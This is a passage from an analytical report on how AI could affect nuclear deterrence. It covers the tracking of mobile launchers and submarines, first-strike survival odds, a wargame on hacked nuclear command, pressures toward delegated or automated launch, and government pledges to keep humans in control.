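Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. They think these weapons could discourage an enemy from starting a war or using nuclear weapons in one, and could save lives if deterrence failed. They also accept that counterforce weapons can provoke arms races and more dangerous ways of deploying nuclear forces. The benefit and the danger are hard to separate because a strike that would save American cities also lowers a for the United States, which gives its opponent a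 reason to raise its estimate of p.

### How many missiles would survive?

An attack can destroy nearly every missile and still fail. If an attacker has a chance k of destroying each of 100 missiles, and the outcomes are independent, the expected number of survivors is 100(1 − k) and the chance that none survives is k¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each missile | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
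|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

A planner would need to know whether the true figure was 95 or 99 per cent, because complete success is about sixty times more likely at 99. No peacetime test could establish which was correct. Even at 99 per cent, at least one missile would more likely than not survive, and it might carry several warheads.

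Outcomes are rarely independent, though, and this can help or hurt the attacker. If the same 100 missiles were on five submarines, with 20 on each, and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of sinking each submarine, the expected number of surviving missiles would still be five. But the chance that none survived would rise from 0.6 per cent to 77 per cent. If the attack failed, at least 20 missiles would be left. Launchers on land can also survive together, for example if a single type of decoy fools the software that tracks them all.

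Missile defences could intercept some of the missiles that survived a first strike. Defences that would be overwhelmed by 100 missiles might stop most of five, and AI might improve them by helping to distinguish warheads from decoys. If the attacker destroyed 95 per cent of the missiles before launch and intercepted 80 per cent of the rest, only 1 per cent would get through, which gives the same odds as the 99 per cent row. Chinese analysts have long worried about this combination of a first strike and missile defences. Wu (2011) calculated in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces* that once the United States had deployed a new interceptor, then expected in 2018, missiles launched from submarines in China's coastal waters would have to pass through three layers of American defences.

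Whether a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack is a matter of judgement. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's defence research institute, NIDS, describes an optimistic school which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect. On this view, a leader in peacetime wouldn't risk losing several cities for a 37 per cent chance of escaping retaliation. That seems right for peacetime, but in a crisis a leader who felt sure of being attacked would compare losing several cities with losing many more, and might prefer to strike first.

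### Following missiles on the road

AI might matter most for mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry and fire missiles. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's launchers. Lieber and Press argue that the United States could now do much better, with radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data processing. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, also describes major powers' growing ability to destroy moving targets.

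An attacker has to find each launcher, distinguish it from other vehicles, follow it and hit it before it moves away. AI would help by combining data from different sources, which is called data fusion. A camera satellite may spot a launcher leaving its garage, a radar satellite may pick it up again after dark, and a listening satellite may locate its radio when the crew reports in. Software can check whether all three detections fit one vehicle, and can do this for thousands of vehicles at once. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* argues that to keep a launcher hidden, its owner must now defeat several kinds of sensor at once, but adds that the attacker comes to depend on data networks and satellite links that could fail.

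Cameras alone aren't enough for a disarming first strike. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) estimate that daylight and clear skies allow satellite photography over land for about 30 per cent of all hours on average. They checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found all four visible at the same time for less than 1 per cent of the year. They conclude that even continuous satellite photography shouldn't significantly threaten nuclear forces.

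Radar works at night and through cloud, but for a long time it was too expensive to use everywhere. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. Fetter and Sankaran report that it would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given place at one-metre resolution 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Covering a place 75 per cent of the time would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing roughly $1 billion.

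*Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) examined whether a proposed American radar system of this kind could follow China's DF-31 missiles. Li, a Chinese physicist and arms control specialist, doubted that it could track them persistently if China took countermeasures. But he also thought the missiles' survival was not guaranteed, given the size of the American arsenal.

Radar satellites have since become far cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5–10 million each, with a resolution as fine as 25 centimetres. But they are much less powerful, and Fetter and Sankaran calculate that each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground as a satellite in the 2007 study. Covering the same ground would therefore take about a hundred of them and cost $500 million to $1 billion, so the price of surveying a given area has fallen much less than the price of a satellite.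 Still, a hundred satellites pass overhead more often than one, and Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands could keep the Earth's surface under persistent watch.

Drones can linger over a smaller area, and Horowitz describes how they might track launchers continuously. But an attacker can't fly them over another country in peacetime without risking a confrontation, and air defences could shoot them down in a war.

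Even perfect surveillance gives an attacker only a mobile launcher's position at one moment. A launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour could travel 25 kilometres during the 30-minute flight of a long-range missile, so it could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would narrow the area, but the attacker would still have to fire from closer, send new coordinates to a weapon in flight, or use many warheads against one launcher.

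The attacker also has to do this to every launcher at about the same time, because an attack on the first would alert the rest. If each of 100 launchers were in view 95 per cent of the time, and the gaps in coverage were independent, all 100 would be in view together about 0.6 per cent of the time, or 52 hours a year. An aggressor planning a surprise attack could wait for one of those hours, but a government that fears an imminent attack can't. This obstacle therefore protects best against preemption, the kind of first strike that a crisis makes most tempting.

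Horowitz thinks an attacker would hesitate because so many things could go wrong. He also observes that a plan to track and strike all the launchers at the same time would depend heavily on unproven technology.

### Searching for submarines

A submerged submarine is harder to find than a truck because radar and light barely penetrate seawater. Searchers rely mostly on sound. Machine learning could help by picking a faint engine noise out of the background or by predicting where a submarine is likely to be. Horowitz also describes placing sensors in advance across narrow passages, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to give warning when a submarine passes through.

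Submarines were sometimes vulnerable long before machine learning. Lieber and Press write that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War. Wu judged China's Type 094 submarine noisy enough to be vulnerable even in shallow water, though his assessment dates from 2011. Better listening software threatens a government with a few noisy submarines much more than one with many quiet submarines.

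But following a submarine across an ocean is harder than detecting it as it passes a sensor. An underwater drone that trailed it would have to be quiet enough to avoid detection, yet carry enough battery power to keep up for weeks. It would also have to report the submarine's position for targeting, but water blocks most radio signals, and the drone could lose the submarine if it surfaced to transmit. Horowitz adds that even for British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known passages, the number of sensors needed would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI.

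Some analysts hope to find submarines from space by the waves they make on the surface. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a fast, shallow submarine raises waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a radar satellite might see if operators already knew where to point it. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves, so no amount of data processing could find it from its waves.

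Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that better sensors, autonomous vehicles and underwater communication can threaten Chinese, Russian and American missile submarines, but can also protect them from anything sent to track them. For example, a navy that controls its coastal waters could use underwater drones to check whether anything is following a submarine as it leaves port.

### AI can help the side that hides

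Better software could make the physical limits matter less for an attacker, unless the defender responds. Edward Geist, an American defence analyst, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may increase uncertainty in war rather than reduce it, because a defender can use AI to deceive the sensors and algorithms searching for its weapons.

Deception doesn't always need AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile launcher that looked exactly like an ordinary lorry from the outside and weighed about as much as a loaded one when carrying its missile. Fetter and Sankaran write that analysts couldn't have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads, even with the best satellite images. An algorithm that correctly identified the launcher 99.9 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of ordinary lorries would still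 flag hundreds of them.

AI could make other kinds of deception cheaper. Generative AI produces new text, images or signals that resemble its training data. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that a government could use it to create false radio messages that sound like a missile unit's. The government could then deploy hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for each real one. If 100 decoys surrounded each of 100 launchers and an attacker couldn't tell them apart, it would have to strike 10,100 targets instead of 100.

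The attacker's software would also have to cope with countermeasures that were missing from its training data. A government needn't use all its decoys, disguises and jammers in peacetime exercises, when the attacker would be collecting that data. In a long conventional war, the attacker might learn from its mistakes, but Fetter and Sankaran think it is unlikely to get that opportunity in the run-up to a nuclear war.

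Hiding also has weaknesses. A decoy that fools one satellite may fail against three kinds of sensor, and a defender can't easily find out how well its deception works against an enemy's secret algorithms. Deception may therefore do more to make an attacker doubt its strike than to make a defender feel safe. Both matter, because the attacker's doubt keeps its value of *a* high, while the defender's worry raises its own estimate of *p*.

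### Attacking missiles before launch

*The New Republic* claims that AI is increasingly part of American "left of launch" work, but the idea of attacking missiles on the ground instead of in flight is older. A 2017 Atlantic Council report called for changing "a purely defensive battle" into one that takes "the fight" to the source. It dealt with shorter-range missiles in regional wars, where defenders may have to stop large numbers of cheap weapons with a few expensive interceptors. Inside Science, a science news service, reported that the United States and its allies were developing ways to destroy North Korea's weapons before it could use them, and that some experts feared this would upset the balance.

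Attacking a missile before launch requires a judgement that the opponent is about to fire it, whereas intercepting it in flight requires only evidence that it has been fired. Every attack before launch is therefore a form of preemption, even if the military calls it missile defence. AI would help to spot launch preparations but, as in the earlier example of a missile being fuelled, might not reveal their purpose. The faster the opponent can fire, the earlier the attacker has to act and the weaker the evidence will be.

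A conventional attack may also hit nuclear weapons by accident or design. Where nuclear and conventional forces are entangled, a government that loses several launchers in a day may not know whether its enemy wants to win the conventional war or to disarm it. With secret cyber sabotage, the attacker may not be sure that it has worked, while a victim who discovers it may conclude that a larger attack is about to begin.

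SIPRI reports that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to attack parts of Russia's nuclear force, namely long-range bomber bases and a radar that warns of missile attack. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, which lists conditions under which the country might use nuclear weapons, puts more emphasis on attacks from the air and mentions uncrewed aircraft. Yet Russia did not respond to Ukraine's attacks with nuclear weapons.

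That is only partly reassuring. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to think that losing some bombers was the start of a Ukrainian nuclear attack. Russia's submarines and land-based missiles were also still intact. The same damage during a crisis with the United States might look like the first stage of a disarming strike. The attacks also provide little evidence about how easily hidden weapons can be found, since aircraft at an airfield and a large fixed radar are easy to locate.

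### Would a large lead in AI change this?

Most of these limits apply to existing or foreseeable tools. Some recent writers think that advanced AI could remove these limits. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could undermine mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side could devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, bases this argument on AI that does scientific and engineering work, which might help a country design and field new weapons quickly enough to disable a rival's silos, mobile launchers and submarines all at once.

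Others treat this as an open question. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, will break the system of deterrence that has kept the superpowers from total war. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed their article on the subject on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The host, Rodriguez, quotes them in a summary of the interview as saying that if AI did undermine deterrence, it could make a state unrivalled in its ability to coerce others. They leave open whether AI will give states that ability.

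Pimpale assumes that AI will help to invent better sensors, so the objection that current ones aren't good enough doesn't apply. But the leading country would still have to build and test the sensors and weapons, put many of them into orbit or under the sea, and make them work together the first time. Its rivals would probably notice some of this and could respond with more missiles, quieter submarines or better decoys. They might even start a preventive war, attacking before the system was ready in order to stop a future danger rather than an imminent attack. This could happen even if the system would never have worked.

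Specialists who have examined the separate technologies are more sceptical. Glaser's *The end of MAD?* (2025) introduces a set of journal articles on mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence. He writes that, overall, they suggest American prospects for damage limitation (destroying enough enemy weapons to make retaliation bearable) are "poor and declining". According to the MIT Security Studies Program's *The End of MAD?* (2025), the project responded to recent research that had suggested the opposite.

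Glaser's judgement deserves considerable weight because it draws on work about each part of the problem, whereas Pimpale's depends on how fast AI research will move and how quickly factories can follow. But Glaser's judgement covers only foreseeable technology, and Fetter and Sankaran look only 10 to 20 years ahead. It also applies better to large arsenals than to small ones. SIPRI expects large and varied nuclear forces to remain relatively secure, but thinks smaller, less varied ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. Lieber and Press similarly expected the most powerful countries to be able to protect their weapons and weaker ones to struggle. If AI makes a disarming strike more tempting, it will probably do so first in a confrontation between a strong country and a much weaker one.

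### Fearing a capability that doesn't exist

The threshold depends on what leaders believe about a, b and p, so belief in a disarming capability can affect a crisis even if the capability is not real. An attacker might overestimate how well it can track launchers. If a screen showed 100 launchers, each with a high confidence score, a leader might not know that 20 were decoys and that another 20 real launchers were missing from the screen. The leader would then act as if a were 40 when it was really 80 or more.

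A country can also be mistaken in feeling threatened. The Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018) reports that some Western scholars thought the United States might be able to destroy all of China's nuclear weapons in a first strike, and that some Chinese strategists feared the same. SIPRI thinks China is probably building up its nuclear forces partly out of concern about advanced American conventional weapons, which SIPRI expects to become more autonomous. The online essay *AI and ISR* argues that once a disarming strike looks possible, rivals have to assume that the other side is planning one, whatever it actually intends.

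The United States would find it hard to reassure China that it can't track Chinese missile submarines. It couldn't prove this without revealing how well its sensors worked, and China would have little reason to believe the demonstration was complete. *Tides of Change* (Carnegie Endowment, 2018), an analysis of China's submarine force, warns that foreign navies could follow these submarines with uncrewed vehicles and other non-nuclear forces. China would then have to decide how to respond to a conventional threat to its nuclear weapons, and might come under pressure to reconsider its promise never to use them first. It would have to decide without knowing whether the foreign navies were looking for attack submarines instead, or would lose track of the missile submarines a day later.

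However, a country that fears for its arsenal doesn't necessarily gain by striking first. If it has 100 missiles and its opponent has thousands of warheads, a first strike would leave most of the opponent's force intact and bring devastating retaliation. Its a might be 95 and its b 100, in which case it would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that an attack was coming before striking first made sense. Reciprocal fear is most dangerous when each side could largely disarm the other. A weaker country is more likely to try to keep its weapons usable, for example by loosening control over them, or to threaten limited nuclear use in the hope of stopping a war it is losing. Lieber told Inside Science that such a threat can make sense for the weaker side, because escalation might force a stalemate.

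In a crisis, a government may order its mobile launchers out of their garages and its submarines out of port, where they will be much harder to hit. Fetter and Sankaran point out that an opponent who detects the preparations might see a last chance to attack before the weapons disperse, even if it could never track them afterwards. Suppose striking first makes sense for the opponent if the chance of war is above 40 per cent today, but only if it is above 80 per cent tomorrow, after the weapons have dispersed. A leader who puts the chance at 50 per cent then has a reason to strike today but not tomorrow. Keeping more of the force dispersed at all times would remove that deadline, but it would also put more nuclear weapons on the road and at sea in peacetime.

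## Does fear of losing control push governments to delegate or automate launch?

A government that expects an enemy to destroy its nuclear weapons, or to cut it off from them, may give up some control in advance so that it can still use them. It can adopt launch on warning, pre-delegation or automated launch, or plan to use nuclear weapons early in a war. These options make it harder for an enemy to prevent a launch, but they also make a mistaken or unnecessary launch more likely.

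Which option suits a government depends on what it fears. Launch on warning fires missiles before an attack lands, but it does not help if hackers have already blocked the launch order. Pre-delegation and automated launch can work without an order from the capital, so they offer some protection against both hacking and decapitation. A government losing a conventional war may fear that enemy forces will soon overrun its nuclear weapons, which gives it a reason to use them early.

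### What history supports

The best evidence concerns fear of decapitation. American pre-delegation during the Cold War and the Soviet Perimeter system both support the claim that this fear leads governments to pre-delegate launch authority better than the claim that it leads them to automate launch, because by most accounts people still had a role in both.

Fear of hacking has so far had milder effects. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports that the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into the American nuclear command system, inspired President Reagan to order a review of the system's digital weaknesses. A 1984 directive warned that foreign countries were already exploiting electronic systems. It was about security, and nothing in this episode suggests that Reagan gave commanders or computers more authority to launch.

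There is no known case of an unauthorised nuclear launch under pre-delegation, although American commanders held advance authority for about 30 years. This is only modest reassurance, because even if the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of 30 years without such a launch would have been 74 per cent.

How much risk of a mistaken launch a government should accept depends on how much pre-delegation lowers the risk of a decapitation strike. Suppose a government sees a 6 per cent chance of such a strike during a crisis, and expects pre-delegation to cut this to 2 per cent by deterring the enemy. If a mistaken launch would be as disastrous as the strike, pre-delegation makes sense as long as it adds less than 4 percentage points to the risk of a mistaken launch. But if the chance of a strike was really 1 per cent, pre-delegation could remove at most 1 point of risk, and a government that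 added 3 points to the risk of a mistaken launch would have made itself less safe.

### A wargame about hacked nuclear command

No cyberattack is publicly known to have disabled a government's nuclear command, so Schneider and colleagues used a wargame to study how people might respond to the threat of one. The 580 players formed 115 teams at locations including the US Naval War College, Harvard, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71 per cent were American, 56 per cent had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16 per cent said they had nuclear expertise.

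Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a fictional country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Both countries had nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered a preemptive nuclear strike. Teams wrote a response plan for each scenario, but no opposing team responded to the plans.

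The researchers randomly varied whether the team had a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, and whether the neighbour had one that could do the same to the team. They described the two weapons in nearly identical words. Each had a high probability of success, but it was unclear how long its effect would last.

| | Only the team had a cyber weapon | Both sides had one | Only the neighbour had one | Neither had one |
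|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used nuclear weapons, first scenario | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

In the second scenario, 9 per cent of all teams, or only about ten, used nuclear weapons, so the 21 and 11 per cent figures are imprecise. But all of the teams that used nuclear weapons had a cyber weapon. If about half of all teams had one and it made no difference to nuclear use, the chance that all of these teams would have one is less than 1 in 500. This calculation is not in the article.

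Vulnerability to hacking didn't produce the rush to strike first that many scholars had predicted. No team cited it in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Among players whose team was vulnerable and had no cyber weapon of its own, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability encouraged nuclear restraint. In a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), Schneider says that uncertainty made players confused and anxious, which slowed them down.

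Players wrote that they doubted whether their nuclear weapons would work if they tried to use them, and this doubt caused some of their restraint. That is worrying because a leader with the same doubt may hold back today but has a strong reason to find a way of launching that hackers can't block.

### Did players want to automate launch?

Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" responded to the vulnerability by choosing pre-delegation or automated launch. Their discussion of these choices gives no percentage and doesn't separate the two, so it supports the claim that vulnerability can make people willing to loosen control, but doesn't show how often they preferred automated launch to pre-delegation. One player wrote that the vulnerability encouraged "devolution and autonomy of nuclear command", as well as a return to analogue equipment.

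In the plans they quote, one vulnerable team wanted to emphasise "dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another planned to tell the world that every nuclear site could retaliate on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. A third gave lower commanders authority to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on the command system, even if the enemy hadn't used nuclear weapons. It planned to inform the neighbour of this. These teams hoped that announcing the arrangements would discourage an attack, but the third team's order could have turned a cyberattack into a nuclear war.

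Schneider has described the appeal of automation more strongly to journalists. She told Andersen, in *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, that in many games, players who feared a breakdown of command wanted to automate nuclear launch completely. He writes that they wanted this "with surprising regularity". Her remark is useful because she ran the games, but it doesn't provide the missing percentage. Andersen also emphasises players such as former heads of state and senior NATO officers, although 18 per cent of the players were students or at the start of their careers.

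The players could choose automation without having to design a system, wait for engineers to build it or find out whether it worked. Andersen similarly asks whether any automated system could be in place before the crisis ended. A real government could quickly delegate authority by sending an order to its officers, but it could probably automate launch during a crisis only if it had already built the system.

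The researchers also made the game a severe test of vulnerability by inventing an unusually powerful cyber weapon and telling the vulnerable teams, through intelligence reports, that it existed. Real hackers would try to keep their access secret so that the victim couldn't remove it. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* warns that attacks on nuclear command give governments reasons to misrepresent the balance of power. A government that doesn't know about a weakness won't delegate authority because of it, but may take risks because it believes its weapons still work.

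### How confidence on one side creates fear on the other

Teams with a cyber weapon usually used it. In the second scenario, 82 per cent used it when only they had one, and 92 per cent did when both sides had one. Just over 30 per cent of teams without one still wrote one into their plans.

Of the 43 teams whose written plans for the second scenario discussed counterforce, 39 included a cyberattack on nuclear command, and 19 of those also planned attacks by other means, such as air strikes or special forces. Some vulnerable teams attacked out of fear. One assumed its own command system was compromised and decided to hack the neighbour's to buy time.

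A government that fears losing control may have good reason to expect an attack on its command system, because an opponent may see hacking as a cheap and quiet way to prevent a nuclear launch. Players often considered hacking less escalatory than a military strike, but the government under attack might see it very differently, particularly if it had already ordered its officers to retaliate for a successful attack on the command system.

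### The price of a more resilient command system

A government can make its command system harder to disable without delegating or automating launch. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, explains that this depends on the network's shape. If all orders pass through a few centres, leaders can control them closely, but losing one centre may cripple the system. With many centres and several routes between them, orders can go round the damage. But such a network costs more, is harder to control, and has more places where an intruder might enter.

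AI can make warning networks both more and less resilient. It can combine data from many sensors, so the network keeps working when some fail. But this often means sending the data to a few large processing centres. An attacker who couldn't disable hundreds of sensors might still disable one of those centres, or secretly feed it false data. Schneider argues that if this left a government without a secure second strike, the government might put more forces on alert and delegate authority.

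She considers false data the most dangerous kind of cyberattack, because operators who discover it might stop trusting the whole system. It is less clear that they would then launch by mistake, since she writes in the same article that people have so far been overly cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when hacking might be the cause. Distrust could instead paralyse operators, which a government worried about decapitation wants to avoid.

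### Could a war be lost before leaders can decide?

Leaders might also loosen control because they fear a very fast conventional defeat. Armed forces want AI partly so that they can act at "machine speed" and move again before an opponent has reacted. Horowitz argues that if leaders think a war could be over before they have time to consider using nuclear weapons, they have an incentive to decide in advance, through launch on warning or pre-delegation.

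He replies that governments' plans for using nuclear weapons often start from a conventional war that has gone badly, so they already allow for stress and short deadlines. Rapid defeat also needn't undermine nuclear deterrence. If a country loses its army in three days instead of three weeks, its missile submarines are no easier to find, and its leaders can still threaten to retaliate for a nuclear attack.

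A plan isn't very reassuring, however, if it calls for early nuclear use. Schneider recalls that for much of the Cold War, American strategy relied on nuclear weapons because officials expected Soviet forces to overrun NATO quickly without them. A plan might also assume that a war will unfold at a certain speed. If leaders expected ten days of fighting before they had to consider nuclear use, and AI made the fighting five times as fast, they would have only two days. They could respond by deciding faster, by delegating the decision or by dropping the plan.

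The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 suggests that AI can speed up parts of a conventional war. But nobody has shown that a nuclear-armed government has loosened control over its weapons in response. The idea that one would do so is still conjecture, and is most plausible for a country that keeps short-range nuclear weapons near the front, where a fast-advancing enemy could capture or destroy them.

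### When conventional and nuclear forces share a command system

Horowitz accepts that shared command systems could complicate his reply. Even a government that has planned carefully for the loss of its army could lose its links to its nuclear forces if an enemy attacks the communications its army uses.

This could happen without anyone intending to start a nuclear war. Schneider quotes the nuclear security expert James Acton, who argues that in a war between the United States and either China or Russia, both sides would have strong incentives to attack communications and warning systems that serve conventional forces. Over time, such attacks could badly damage nuclear command too. The side attacked would then know less about what was happening and have less time in which it could be sure of sending an order. Acton notes that this applies both to attacks on American systems and to American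 attacks on others.

During the Cold War, such an attack would have been easier to interpret. Schneider told Texas National Security Review that missile-warning satellites had only that mission and everyone knew it, so attacking them would clearly have been escalatory. Governments now also use sensors for warning that serve other purposes, such as tracking ships or monitoring the weather. An attacker may not know which of these sensors matter for nuclear warning.

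The problem can extend to countries without nuclear weapons. In *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) count fourteen states with nuclear command systems, only nine of which have nuclear weapons. The other five are presumably allies that host American nuclear bombs.

Separating nuclear from conventional systems would reduce these mistakes, but Schneider argues that it would also make an attacker more certain about what it is hitting, which helps an attacker who intends to disable nuclear forces. Some scholars also think that links between civilian and military networks encourage restraint, because a cyberattack on one might do unwanted damage to the other. A separate network therefore protects best if it also has enough backups to survive a deliberate attack.

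During four days of fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, India struck an air base near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan didn't use those weapons, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day. This shows that a conventional strike near a nuclear headquarters needn't lead to nuclear use, but a strike that cut Pakistan's command links would be a harder test of its restraint.

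### Do confident governments take fewer risks with AI?

Horowitz argues that a government's use of AI in nuclear forces will depend mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability. A confident government has little reason to accept a fast but unreliable system, but one that expects to lose its weapons or leaders may accept the danger because waiting also looks dangerous. He applies this argument to the United States, Russia, North Korea and Pakistan. The table adds China and India and roughly describes each country's position.

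| | Arsenal and geography | Regime and doctrine | Public signs of looser control or autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Thousands of warheads; quiet submarines; distant from its main rivals | Democracy; keeps the options of first use and launch on warning | Past pre-delegation; officials now cautious about AI |
| Russia | Thousands of warheads; submarines and mobile launchers; vast territory | Autocracy; may answer some conventional attacks with nuclear weapons | Perimeter; Poseidon |
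| China | Hundreds of warheads and growing; large territory; noisier submarines | One-party state; promises never to use nuclear weapons first | American officials report a move towards launch on warning |
| North Korea | Probably dozens of warheads; small territory | One-man rule; law permits first use | Law requiring automatic retaliation |
| Pakistan | Up to about 200 warheads; borders its main enemy | Military dominates nuclear policy; doesn't rule out first use | Short-range weapons that might need pre-delegation |
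| India | Up to about 200 warheads; few missile submarines; larger territory than Pakistan | Democracy; promises, with exceptions, not to use nuclear weapons first | Little public sign |

The United States and North Korea fit the thesis best. American officials have secure submarines and have shown little interest in automating launch. Shanahan, a strong supporter of military AI who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, called nuclear command "the one area I pause", according to Andersen. North Korea has few weapons and an obvious reason to fear decapitation. Schneider thinks a small extra doubt about its command system could lead it to strike first. However, the wargame tested only equally strong countries, and North Korea's law isn't evidence that it has automated anything.

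Russia is harder to explain because it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, along with mobile launchers and submarines, yet it has shown the most interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz suggests that because Russia sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's, it may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it adds fear of losing a conventional war as a second cause. This fear can lead a country to take risks with AI even if it is confident that it could retaliate for a nuclear attack.

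The Soviet case also suggests that Horowitz's idea of confidence should separate confidence that weapons will survive an attack from confidence that someone will be able to order their use. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it built Perimeter, but the missile engineer Viktor Surikov said its leaders doubted that their communications and launch systems would work after an attack. The United States likewise pre-delegated authority to use nuclear weapons while it had a huge arsenal. Leaders may therefore delegate or automate launch even when they expect their weapons to survive.

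A larger arsenal can give a government more reason to act quickly, depending on where it puts the weapons. China could become more confident as its arsenal grows, which should make risky uses of AI less attractive if Horowitz's thesis is right. But many of its new missiles are in silos, which an attacker can locate. China might adopt launch on warning to protect them, and would then depend more on fast and accurate warning software. It would also have to reconcile its promise not to use nuclear weapons first with firing before any enemy warhead had landed.

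Pakistan and India both face very short missile flight times, but their doctrines create different pressures. Pakistan developed short-range nuclear missiles to stop an Indian ground invasion, and commanders near the front might need authority early in a war to fire them before Indian troops reached them. India plans to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so it can wait if its leaders and enough of its weapons survive. If the thesis is right, Pakistan should be more tempted than India to delegate or automate launch. India's temptation should grow too if it came to doubt that it could survive a first strike by Pakistan or China.

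Regime type could affect whether a government takes the risk of delegating launch or the risk of automating it. Horowitz points out that autocrats often distrust their armed forces and may use machines to depend less on soldiers who might be disloyal. An autocrat who feared decapitation might therefore prefer automated launch to giving officers advance authority. But an autocrat who wants personal control may also dislike a machine that can fire without permission. The Soviet Union reportedly rejected an automatic trigger for Perimeter, which shows that an autocracy can decide against fully automated launch.

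The thesis is a reasonable guide to which governments might be tempted to delegate or automate launch, but we can't yet confirm it from the public record. Most of the moves in the table don't involve modern AI, and governments rarely reveal how confident they are. If we infer low confidence from a government's decision to take a risk, no case could disprove the thesis. A fair test needs separate evidence of what leaders believed, such as Surikov's interview.

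What a government is confident about also matters. A government that trusts its own ability to retaliate can wait. But in the wargame, teams that trusted their ability to stop the other side from retaliating were the most likely to use nuclear weapons. Better AI could increase both kinds of confidence in the same country.

### When governments mean different things by deterrence

Even a government with secure forces might misread an opponent that thinks about deterrence differently. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) argues that AI could amplify such differences between Russia and the West. Russian doctrine uses the term "strategic deterrence" for a continuous effort to influence opponents in peace and war, by military and non-military means. She describes the Russian tradition as relying on coercive signals, deliberate ambiguity and early escalation. According to research she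 cites, Western ideas of deterrence rely more on shared norms and economic measures such as sanctions.

Suppose Russia moved missile launchers out of their bases to pressure NATO into ending a conventional operation. Decision-support software built on Western assumptions might classify the move as preparation for a nuclear attack and recommend putting NATO's nuclear forces on alert. Russian software might then classify the alert as preparation for a first strike. Even if both programs worked as designed, each government could become more afraid of losing its weapons. Zatsepina expects AI to cause inadvertent escalation in this way, though the example isn't hers.

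Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. People can make the same mistake without software, as Soviet intelligence officers did in the early 1980s. But the gap between North Korea and the United States in the CSIS benchmark is some evidence that the outputs of AI models reflect different assumptions about different countries.

AI might also help governments notice that they disagree about deterrence. Zatsepina cites work suggesting that AI could simulate a wider range of scenarios and help leaders understand an opponent's motives and red lines. She doubts that such benefits will appear without transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust. Those conditions seem too strict for tools a government uses only to train its own officials. NATO wouldn't need Russia's trust to show its staff several interpretations of a Russian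 missile movement, including that it was a threat meant to stop a war.

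## Do promises to keep humans in control make crises safer?

Several nuclear-armed governments have promised to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons. An opponent who believed the promise in a crisis would have less reason to fear that a software error could start a war. The promises would help even more if they also stopped a frightened government from turning to automated launch.

### What have governments promised?

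| Statement | What people must control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use | American policy |
| American, British and French working paper, July 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use | Political statement |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
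| Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 | The carrying out of a president's decision on nuclear use | Statement of policy in law |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command and control systems, including those that use AI | Not legally binding |

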